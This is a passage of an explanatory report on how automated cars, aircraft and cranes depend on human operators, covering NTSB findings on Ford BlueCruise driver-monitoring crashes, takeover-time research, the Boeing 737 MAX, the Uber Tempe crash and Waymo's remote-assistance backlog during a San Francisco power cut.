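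A stricter limit on single glances might not have caught him either. Each of his looks at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend.

The three glances at the road were probably too short to be useful. People can spot hazards in a fraction of a second when they expect them. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, where half the scenes contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds of road footage to spot hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, and older viewers needed about 0.45. In another study, where only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard, viewers missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards. A nearly empty highway at night is much closer to the second study. The driver also had to notice that the Honda was stationary, mainly from how its image grew as he approached. A glance of 0.2 seconds is good evidence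 that his eyes pointed at the windshield, but he may well have missed what was beyond it.

The system had alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time with a message and a chime. Each alert means he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, and possibly eight; the data do not show which of the two timings applied. After each alert he looked at the road, which reset the timer, and the software did not count how often this happened. He was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second alert.

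### Adding up glances over thirty seconds

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets stricter criteria. As the NTSB summarises them, a car must alert a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a stretch. It must also detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a forward gaze of two seconds resets this count. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough to reset the count.

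It is harder to tell whether the 10-second rule would have alerted him in time. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, by adding the four seconds in the final recording to the five or eight seconds before each alert. This seems too high, because the alert 29 seconds before the impact followed a glance that began at least five seconds earlier, and only the last second of that glance falls within the 30 seconds. Counting only the time within that period gives 10 to 13 seconds, plus any time he looked away in the gaps between recordings. At the lower end, he would have reached the limit just as the car hit the Honda. A two-second look at the road during one of the gaps would also have reset the count.

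The three-second rule would more clearly have changed what happened, because it would have moved the second alert from 8 seconds before the impact to either 10 or 13 seconds before, around the time the Honda came into view. Nobody can know whether the driver would then have kept his eyes on the road.

The 10-second rule is more useful when a driver repeatedly looks away from the road. If a driver kept alternating between 1.4 seconds looking at a screen and 0.4 seconds looking at the road, Ford's timer would never produce an alert, but a Euro NCAP count would reach its limit after about 13 seconds.

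Even this rule, as the NTSB words it, has a loophole. A driver could look away for 9.9 seconds in several short glances, look ahead for two seconds, and begin again, spending nearly 80 per cent of the time looking elsewhere. A running total with no reset would limit the driver to 10 seconds of looking away in any 30. But it could keep alerting a driver who had already put the phone down, because the earlier glances would take up to 30 seconds to drop out of the total.

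### The phone above the steering wheel in Philadelphia

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. According to the police, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

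The gaze readings were a bigger problem here than the quick reset. The Ford's driver received one alert, 26 seconds before the impact, and three seconds later the car registered her eyes on the road. In the last five seconds, every reading placed her gaze in the windshield zone, and the module classified her as attentive with high confidence. But the one image it saved, from two seconds before the crash, showed her left hand around the edge of a dark object near the top of the steering wheel.

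The object looked like a phone. Her phone records showed no call or text at that moment, but investigators did not have the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app. They therefore tested whether the camera would have detected a driver looking at a phone in that position.

Investigators ran the test in November 2024 in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted the steering column and a male volunteer's posture until the camera's live picture matched the saved image. He held a six-by-three-inch phone above the wheel so that only its bottom edge was visible to the camera. He looked at a series of targets and said "done" each time, and the investigators noted which zone the software had chosen.

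| Where the volunteer looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Two markers on the windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Two markers just below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments for one; the other alternated between instruments and windshield | Instruments |

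The software could distinguish the windshield from the dashboard below it, but it classed looking at the phone as looking at the road in both phone positions. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held high enough lies in the same direction as the road behind it.

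The test used one parked car and one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It shows that the driver could have used her phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did. Euro NCAP's criteria cover this case by requiring the system to detect a phone held at certain positions on the upper part of the steering wheel. A camera would presumably have to recognise the phone or how the driver is holding it, since gaze direction is not enough.

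The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring systems on all new Level 2 cars to distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object between the driver and the road. It also recommended that the systems add up short glances away from the road and issue alerts at intervals that minimize eyes-off-road time. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

Those changes might not have helped the system detect the driver's other impairment. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction, so it counts a drunk driver who faces forward as attentive. A separate Ford feature looks for drowsiness in the way the driver steers, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

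### Other causes of the crashes and Ford's response

The NTSB identified causes other than the monitoring system in both crashes. In San Antonio, it found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in the lane. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with distraction, probably by the phone.

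Speed also contributed in Philadelphia. At 45 mph, the driver could have had a clear view of the stopped car for 7.9 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds at the speed she was travelling. Ford sold the car with a feature that adjusts its cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise could run without it. Drivers could also set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

The cars' forward sensors did not react to the stopped vehicles either, partly because of how Ford had set their thresholds. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores any vehicle the sensors have not detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous in traffic. Automatic emergency braking remains active at those speeds, but it brakes only at the highest confidence level on a scale from 0 to 5. In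 Philadelphia, the system first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of 0. The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond the system's capabilities.

This made the driver the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car at high speed. Ford required strong evidence before the car would brake for an obstacle, but accepted a fifth of a second of forward gaze as evidence that the driver was watching for obstacles. Each choice reduces false alarms, but together they allowed both cars to hit a stationary vehicle without slowing down.

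Ford's public response emphasised that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford also promised to give the recommendations serious consideration. It had earlier told regulators that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse (Jacobs, *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*). Ford's statements are compatible with the NTSB's findings, because the timer reset exactly as Ford had specified and the NTSB criticised the specification itself.

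Ford also argues that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", a condition the monitoring system is meant to check. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, which show that some drivers stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings while the company was developing the system. Jacobs reports that in one early trial, which used a General Motors system for comparison, 80 per cent of participants missed critical cues when the automation disengaged. Ford says it improved the dashboard graphics and alert messages before launch and has seen no sign of confusion since.

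Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise. That total would be better evidence of safety if it came with the crash rate of comparable cars on the same roads, and it doesn't show for how many of those miles drivers were watching the road. In Ford's favour, the NTSB considers a camera with torque sensing better than torque sensing alone, and approves of restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways.

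### False alarms and misses

Setting every limit lower would also have produced more false alarms. Most drivers are attentive most of the time, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a driver is inattentive in 2 per cent of moments. A monitor detects 95 per cent of those moments, and it wrongly raises an alert in 2 per cent of the attentive ones. In 10,000 moments:

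- The driver is inattentive in 200. The monitor detects 190 of these and misses 10.
- The driver is attentive in 9,800. The monitor raises a false alarm in 196 of these.

The monitor therefore gives 386 alerts, of which 190, or about 49 per cent, are correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

P(inattentive, given an alert) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.49

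This monitor classifies 98 per cent of moments correctly, but slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong. Changing one number at a time shows which numbers matter most.

| Change to the example | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Detection rises from 95% to 99% | 50% |
| False alarms fall from 2% to 0.5% | 80% |
| The driver is inattentive in 20% of moments | 92% |

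Reducing false alarms improves the alerts much more than improving detection, which barely helps. The last row also shows that the same monitor can seem unreliable to a careful driver and accurate to a careless one.

In this example, the absence of an alert is much stronger evidence than an alert. The driver is inattentive in only 10 of the 9,614 moments without an alert, or about 0.1 per cent. But the misses cluster in situations the sensor cannot distinguish from attentive driving, such as when the driver holds a phone above the steering wheel, and in those situations the rate is higher than the average.

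Under Bayes' rule, evidence is useful only if it is more probable under one explanation than under the other. In the Dearborn test, the camera gave a windshield reading whether the volunteer looked at the windshield or at the phone. If the chance that a driver was looking at a phone in that position was 2 per cent before such a reading, it is still about 2 per cent afterwards. Twenty-five readings in five seconds do not change this, because none of them can distinguish the two cases. A monitor that treated each reading as independent evidence, using the rates in the example above, would put the chance of inattention at about 1 in 370,000 after three readings, only because it counted the same error three times.

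Repeated readings help when errors are random, which is one reason to use a timer. Suppose a camera takes five readings a second and misreads 2 per cent of them at random. A driver who is looking at the road will almost never produce 25 off-road readings in a row, so a five-second timer removes nearly all of these false alarms. The reset rule can undo some of the benefit. If a single reading of "road" clears the timer, a driver who looks at a phone for five seconds has only a 60 per cent chance of an alert at that point (0.98 to the power of 25), because a stray reading restarts the count in the other 40 per cent of cases. If the reset required two seconds of forward gaze, or ten readings in a row, stray readings would almost never trigger it. A longer reset is therefore useful even when the driver isn't trying to fool the system.

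### Measured accuracy of driver monitoring

There is much less evidence on how well a real monitor performs. The NTSB gives the Ford camera's maximum gaze-tracking error as 4.1 degrees, which amounted to 2.6 inches for the volunteer, whose eyes were 36 inches from the lower edge of the windshield zone. That could be enough to confuse the bottom of the windshield with the top of the dashboard. Investigators allowed for the error by placing their markers at least 2.6 inches from the edge, so their test provides little evidence about looks closer to the edge.

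The volunteer looked at 15 targets. The software chose the right zone for 12, chose the wrong zone for the two looks at the phone, and alternated between zones for the remaining one. These results do not show that the system is 80 per cent accurate, because the investigators chose the targets to investigate a suspected weakness. The test also measured only whether the software could identify where the volunteer was looking. Measuring how often it detects inattention would require a large sample of ordinary driving and an independent way to establish when each driver was inattentive.

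Independent organisations have begun to rate these systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published its test procedures in March 2024. They test how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether it resists tricks such as hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, also publishes ratings. The NTSB notes that the two organisations disagreed about some vehicles, but that both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. A system can therefore receive a good rating and still have the weaknesses that the two crashes exposed.

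The United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported in March 2026, although NHTSA had presented some early research results the previous November. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

Even perfect gaze tracking would miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Newsday (2026) that people who can take their hands off the wheel will probably "take their minds off the driving task" too. Daydreaming is also much harder to stage in a test than phone use or a long look at the floor, because it is hard to make a volunteer daydream and to confirm that they are doing so.

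### How evidence goes out of date

A simple calculation shows how long a reading stays useful. For example, a crane's remote supervisor presses a key at noon, showing that she is at her desk. The link to her console then fails for ten minutes, and the crane's software has to estimate whether she is still there.

Assume that a supervisor who is at the desk leaves within the next minute with probability 0.05, and that one who is away returns within the next minute with probability 0.10. If P is the probability that she is present now, the probability a minute later is:

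P(next minute) = 0.95 × P + 0.10 × (1 − P)

The first term covers the case where the operator is present and stays, and the second covers the case where she is away and comes back. The estimate starts at certainty at noon, falls quickly, and then levels off.

| Minutes since the key press | Probability that the supervisor is present |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 73% |
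| 30 | 67% |

The probability that the supervisor is at her desk n minutes after the key press is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.85ⁿ. The 2/3 is the long-run share of time she spends at her desk, calculated as 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.10). Once the estimate has fallen to that level, the key press is no longer useful, and the software relies only on her general habits.

A supervisor who is present at 12:10 may have left and returned during the previous ten minutes. The probability that she stayed throughout is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. If the crane needs somebody who has watched the load continuously, it should use this lower figure.

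Evidence of absence goes out of date in the same way. If the desk were empty at noon, the chance that somebody was there ten minutes later would be 54 per cent. The software should therefore not store "absent" indefinitely, any more than it should "present", and should try to reach the supervisor again.

When the link comes back, the software can combine the old estimate with new evidence. Suppose the console registers a touch in 60 per cent of minutes when a supervisor is at the desk, and in 2 per cent when the desk is empty, perhaps because a cleaner knocks the mouse. If the console registered a touch in the last minute, Bayes' theorem raises the estimate from 73 per cent to 99 per cent. If it didn't, the estimate falls to 53 per cent. A minute without a touch is weak evidence of absence, because a supervisor watching the camera may have no reason to touch anything.

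The crane then needs a threshold for acting on the estimate, which depends on how bad each error is. If relying on an absent supervisor is 19 times as bad as holding the load unnecessarily, the threshold is 95 per cent, where the expected harm from each error is equal (19 × 0.05 = 1 × 0.95). In this model the estimate falls to 95 per cent after one minute, so the crane needs fresh evidence at least once a minute. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and the crane could rely on a single key press all day because the estimate would never fall that low through age alone.

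Real supervisors leave for lunch and shift changes rather than at random, and the same probabilities would not suit both a quiet afternoon and an emergency. Designers should therefore estimate these probabilities from records of how people use the desk.

Evidence of attention goes out of date much faster. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a fifth of the time, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. A forward glance was therefore almost no evidence that he would still be looking a second later, but it stopped Ford's system from giving an alert for at least another five seconds.

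## Whether the operator can respond in time

An operator who is awake, attentive and willing to help may still respond too late. They have to notice the controller's request, understand the situation, decide what to do and act, and the machine adds further delay. A controller that relies on a person therefore needs an estimate of how long all this takes.

### Comparing the response with the window

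A hypothetical car drives itself on motorways at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and hands over to its driver if something blocks the lane. Its sensors detect a stationary lorry 240 metres ahead. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres (30² divided by 2 × 6), so braking has to begin within the first 165 metres, or 5.5 seconds. The car uses half a second to confirm the obstacle, sound the alert and build up brake pressure. That leaves the driver a response window of five seconds, although the car would take eight seconds to reach the lorry without braking.

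| What the driver does | Typical driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the alert | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Looks up and understands what is ahead | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Decides whether to brake or steer | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Puts down a phone and reaches the controls | 0.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Total | 2.7 s | 7.0 s |

The typical driver starts braking 2.3 seconds before they would reach the lorry. The slow driver starts braking 15 metres from it and hits it at about 97 km/h, so a two-second delay makes the brakes almost useless. This calculation is slightly pessimistic, because people can reach for the wheel while still working out what is happening.

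The designers could make the car safe for the slow driver by giving that driver more time to respond. The driver would have seven seconds if the sensors detected the lorry at 300 metres, or if the car travelled at 90 km/h.

### Takeover times in experiments

Researchers have measured the human part of this sum many times, mostly in driving simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They counted the time from the alert, or the hazard's appearance, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The experiments reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

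Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest average, about 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they are motivated to. Drivers with time to spare sensibly check their mirrors or adjust their seats first.

To isolate other causes, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

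| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual one alone | −1.41 s |

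The results for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert come from five or fewer experiments each. Holding a device delays the driver much more than looking at a fixed screen, partly because the driver has to put the device down. One experiment found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. A gaze camera would not detect this difference, because a driver reading a mounted screen and one reading a phone may both be looking down. Age had no consistent effect, although some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

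The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too optimistic for ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through several conditions, and practice made them faster, whereas a real driver might go months between requests. The reported averages also exclude participants who never responded. On the other hand, only five of the experiments used real cars, and a simulator poses no real danger, so some people may have responded less urgently than they would on a road.

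### Why the average is the wrong number to design for

If operators get only a little more time than the average response takes, many will still respond too late. Response times have a long upper tail. Nobody can respond much faster than the average, but some people take two or three times as long. In 14 of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the mean response time was about 12 per cent higher than the median, the time by which half the drivers had responded.

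For illustration, suppose individual takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve often used for response times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and the same ratio of mean to median. The middle column below shows how many responses in 10,000 would come too late. The last column also assumes that 50 of the 10,000 drivers are asleep and never respond.

| Response window | Late responses per 10,000 | Late or missing, with 50 drivers asleep |
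|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3,284 | 3,318 |
| 5 s | 662 | 709 |
| 7 s | 138 | 187 |
| 10 s | 16 | 66 |
| 15 s | 1 | 51 |

A third of the drivers would miss a three-second window, even though it is longer than the average response time. Lengthening the window helps a great deal up to about ten seconds, the time that one UN regulation requires for certain handovers. Beyond that, most of the drivers who still miss the window will not respond at all, so the car needs a fallback action for them however long it waits.

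The share of late responses a design can accept depends on the number of requests and the harm a late response causes. One late response in 600 might be acceptable if it only makes a warehouse robot wait. In a fleet that makes 10,000 urgent requests a day, the same rate would cause about 17 dangerous events daily.

Real drivers would not follow this curve exactly, and they would take longer to respond if they had more time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot show how much time is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver. Earlier reviews they cite did give figures. One considered less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate.

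### Fast responses and good ones

Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first input, whether or not that input helps. Several experiments found that drivers under heavy mental load or short deadlines responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. One of the earlier reviews associated longer response windows with slower takeovers but better control afterwards. A design that rewards the shortest takeover time could therefore make driving less safe.

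A driver's hands can be back on the wheel well before the driver understands the traffic, and pilots can likewise react within seconds without identifying the fault. Many systems treat the first firm turn of the wheel as proof that the driver is in control, so they may misjudge a driver who grabbed the wheel in alarm before seeing what was ahead. How close the car came to a collision, and how hard the driver braked or steered, would be better measures of whether the handover worked. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish such data alongside response times.

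### Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A high angle reading from a single sensor was enough to activate it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

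According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. On this basis, Boeing classified a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately.

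Boeing tested the assumption, but in an easier situation than the crews later faced. Its engineers moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would have done and observed how pilots responded. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In both accidents, the faulty reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to identify the stabiliser problem amid these warnings.

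On the Lion Air flight that crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every movement with their switches, although only partly in the last few. They were attentive and quick to act, but they did not carry out the procedure that Boeing expected. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They cut off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, cut it off again and landed safely. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing assumed, but the design needed them to do so reliably.

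More detailed instructions did not make the assumed pilot response reliable. In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to cut off the trim motor and leave it off. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off. Preliminary flight data suggest that its crew did cut off the motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data are consistent with the motor being on again about 32 seconds before impact, when MCAS made one more nose-down movement.

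The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to redo the relevant assessments, accounting for every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA apply the same requirement to other airliners. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show the crew which action to take first.

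Regulators changed the aircraft more clearly than they changed the general rules. Before the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required new software that compares both sensors and limits MCAS to one activation for each high-angle event. These changes made the aircraft less dependent on the crew diagnosing the problem quickly and correctly.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) later revised the assessment rules for all new airliner designs, but mainly to deal with hidden failures and inconsistent criteria. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of them from the seven issued in 2019. But one of the four, from 2014, asks manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions when they use new technology. The guidance issued with the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on that subject and on flight crew action.

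The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) has also reviewed the recommendations from the two accidents, and GAMA (2023) treats crew assumptions and pilot response time as separate topics. According to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, the association published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024 and one for choosing representative test pilots a year later. These methods could expose an unrealistic assumption before certification, provided the tests include the confusing alerts that Boeing left out.

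### The one-second delay in Tempe

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Uber's self-driving division had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system and put one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. During a test in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the car depended on this operator to respond within one second, without an alert. At 9:58 p.m., it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

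The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looking down for long periods. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video:

| Time | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classed her as a vehicle | Was looking down, and had been since about 6 s before impact |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The software repeatedly changed its classification and did not predict that she would cross the car's path | Kept looking down |
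| 1.2 s before | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking, without an alert | Looked up at about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s before | The suppression ended, an alert sounded, and the car began to slow gradually | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 s before | Automation disengaged | Turned the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | Was under manual control | Braked |

Uber had designed the one-second suppression because its engineers worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software normally allowed, the car waited one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that, the car would use it. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed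 it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off during testing.

The car covered about 60 feet during that second. The wait was safe only if the operator was already watching, recognised the danger without help and acted almost at once. Even an alert at the start of the second would have left her 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in the experiments. The actual alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

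Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. An operator who did this could have begun to respond before the software recognised the emergency. But the car did not check whether the operator was following the procedures before it suppressed braking. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the video to see whether its staff were paying attention. The company had also stopped putting a second person in each test car, which increased the remaining operator's workload and removed a backup.

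According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the NTSB determined that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed. Her inattention was a serious failure, but Uber had given her a monotonous job and made her the main defence in an emergency lasting about a second. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and changed the software to brake as hard as it was allowed to even when it could not avoid a collision.

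### Delayed and lost links to remote operators

A remote operator goes through the same stages of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, but the communication link adds a delay before the first stage and after the last. Suppose a person drives a car remotely at 50 km/h, the video arrives 0.2 seconds late and the steering commands take 0.1 seconds to travel back. The car moves about 4 metres in those 0.3 seconds. If the person also needs one second to react, the car moves 18 metres before it responds. A varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one, because the operator cannot learn how far ahead to steer.

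Remote assistance is less sensitive to small delays, because the person only answers questions, such as whether a lane is closed. But an answer can still arrive after the scene has changed. Each answer should include the time of the image it was based on, and the car should reject the answer if that image is too old.

The link can also fail altogether, and the car can't tell from silence alone whether the assistant is thinking or the network is down. Engineers usually deal with this with a short, regular signal called a heartbeat. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the car treats the link as lost.

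Choosing how many missed heartbeats to allow is another trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose the control centre sends one heartbeat a second and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. A car that reacted to every missed heartbeat would declare the link lost about every 100 seconds. If it waited for three in a row, false alarms would fall to about one every 12 days, but the car could travel 42 metres at 50 km/h before it detected a real failure. Actual losses tend to come in bursts, such as in a tunnel or on a crowded mobile network, so waiting for three would cause more false alarms than calculated here.

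A heartbeat shows that the equipment at each end can communicate, but not that a person is at the desk. A link can also fail in only one direction, so the assistant may see the car's video and send an answer that never arrives, then turn to another car, believing the problem is solved. To prevent this, the car can confirm each answer it receives, and the assistant's screen can show the request as open until the confirmation arrives. Even with a working link and an attentive assistant, the car may have to wait behind others for an answer.

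### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars also sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service.

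City officials described more serious effects at a hearing in March 2026. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three of the taxis got in the way of emergency responders. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews on two calls, one of them to the substation fire. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

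To see how such a backlog grows, suppose 40 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can clear 80 requests a minute. On a normal day 50 arrive each minute, and the cars rarely wait. During a power cut, 100 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 300 / 80 = 3.75 minutes before an assistant looks at it.

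The assistants are as attentive and fast as they were before the power cut. If each car needs an answer within a minute, a request can wait at most 30 seconds in the queue, because answering it takes another 30. After two minutes, the queue reaches 40 requests and the wait reaches that limit. If the assistants continue to answer in order of arrival, every later request gets its answer too late. By skipping requests they can no longer answer in time, they could still meet the deadline for about 80 in every 100.

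A small increase in the time each request takes can make the queue much longer. If blocked streets made requests harder to judge, and each took 40 seconds instead of 30, the assistants could clear only 60 a minute. The backlog after 15 minutes would double to 600, and the wait would rise to ten minutes. Even at 30 seconds per request, the backlog of 300 would take another 15 minutes to clear if requests fell from 100 to 60 a minute when the power returned.

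The mistake is to plan staffing as if cars needed help independently of one another. A power cut creates the same problem for hundreds of cars at once, and the resulting traffic jam adds more. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and that they worked during smaller outages. But the assumption that an assistant would be free became less reliable as the fleet grew.

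In the invented example, the company would need at least 50 assistants to keep up with 100 requests a minute, and more to clear any backlog. It could instead reduce the requests by a fifth. Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks when the roads are unusually confusing. The 7,000 crossings do not show whether that is safe, because Waymo did not publish how many of them a person had confirmed.

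The cars could also use the length of the queue in their model of the operator. If a car received an estimated wait of four minutes before it reached a junction, it could choose a fallback action while it still had somewhere harmless to stop. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives said the company had introduced a form of triage for operational problems. They declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when capacity would increase, so the city could not calculate how large a surge the service could handle.

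## What the system does when the operator does not answer

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo taxis stood in the road while they waited for answers, and some got in the way of firefighters. Because waiting has consequences too, designers have to decide in advance what a controller will do when no answer comes. A good decision depends on why the operator is silent.

### What silence can mean

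Suppose the owner of the construction yard lets the crane carry out any lift that stays inside the fence unless someone vetoes it within 30 seconds. At least five different situations can result in no veto, and the crane's software registers all of them as the same event.

| Why the supervisor is silent | What might reveal it | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| They looked at the lift and agree | A press on a button marked "seen, no objection" | Proceed |
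| They have left the desk | No activity at the console for some time | Ask a deputy |
| They are busy with another machine | Several open requests on the same screen | Hold, or ask someone with less to do |
| The link is broken | Missing heartbeats | Hold, and try a phone or radio |
| They never saw the request | The console reports that another window covered the message | Ask again, with a sound |

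How safe it is to proceed without an answer therefore depends on how rare the last four situations are and how much harm an unwanted lift would do.

### Holding, asking again and stopping

Holding is safe only while conditions stay safe, and designers can often calculate how long that is. For example, an inspection drone might hover beside a bridge while it waits for permission to fly underneath. If its battery will last another 14 minutes, the flight home takes 6, and the designers want 3 in reserve, the drone can wait 5 minutes. It then has to leave whether or not anyone has answered.

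Repeating the request helps if the operator missed it, especially if the system uses a different channel the second time. If the operator is overloaded, repeating it adds to the load. The system can avoid this by asking someone else, but that person needs enough authority, information and time to decide. A deputy who receives the request with ten seconds left will probably refuse it or approve it without looking.

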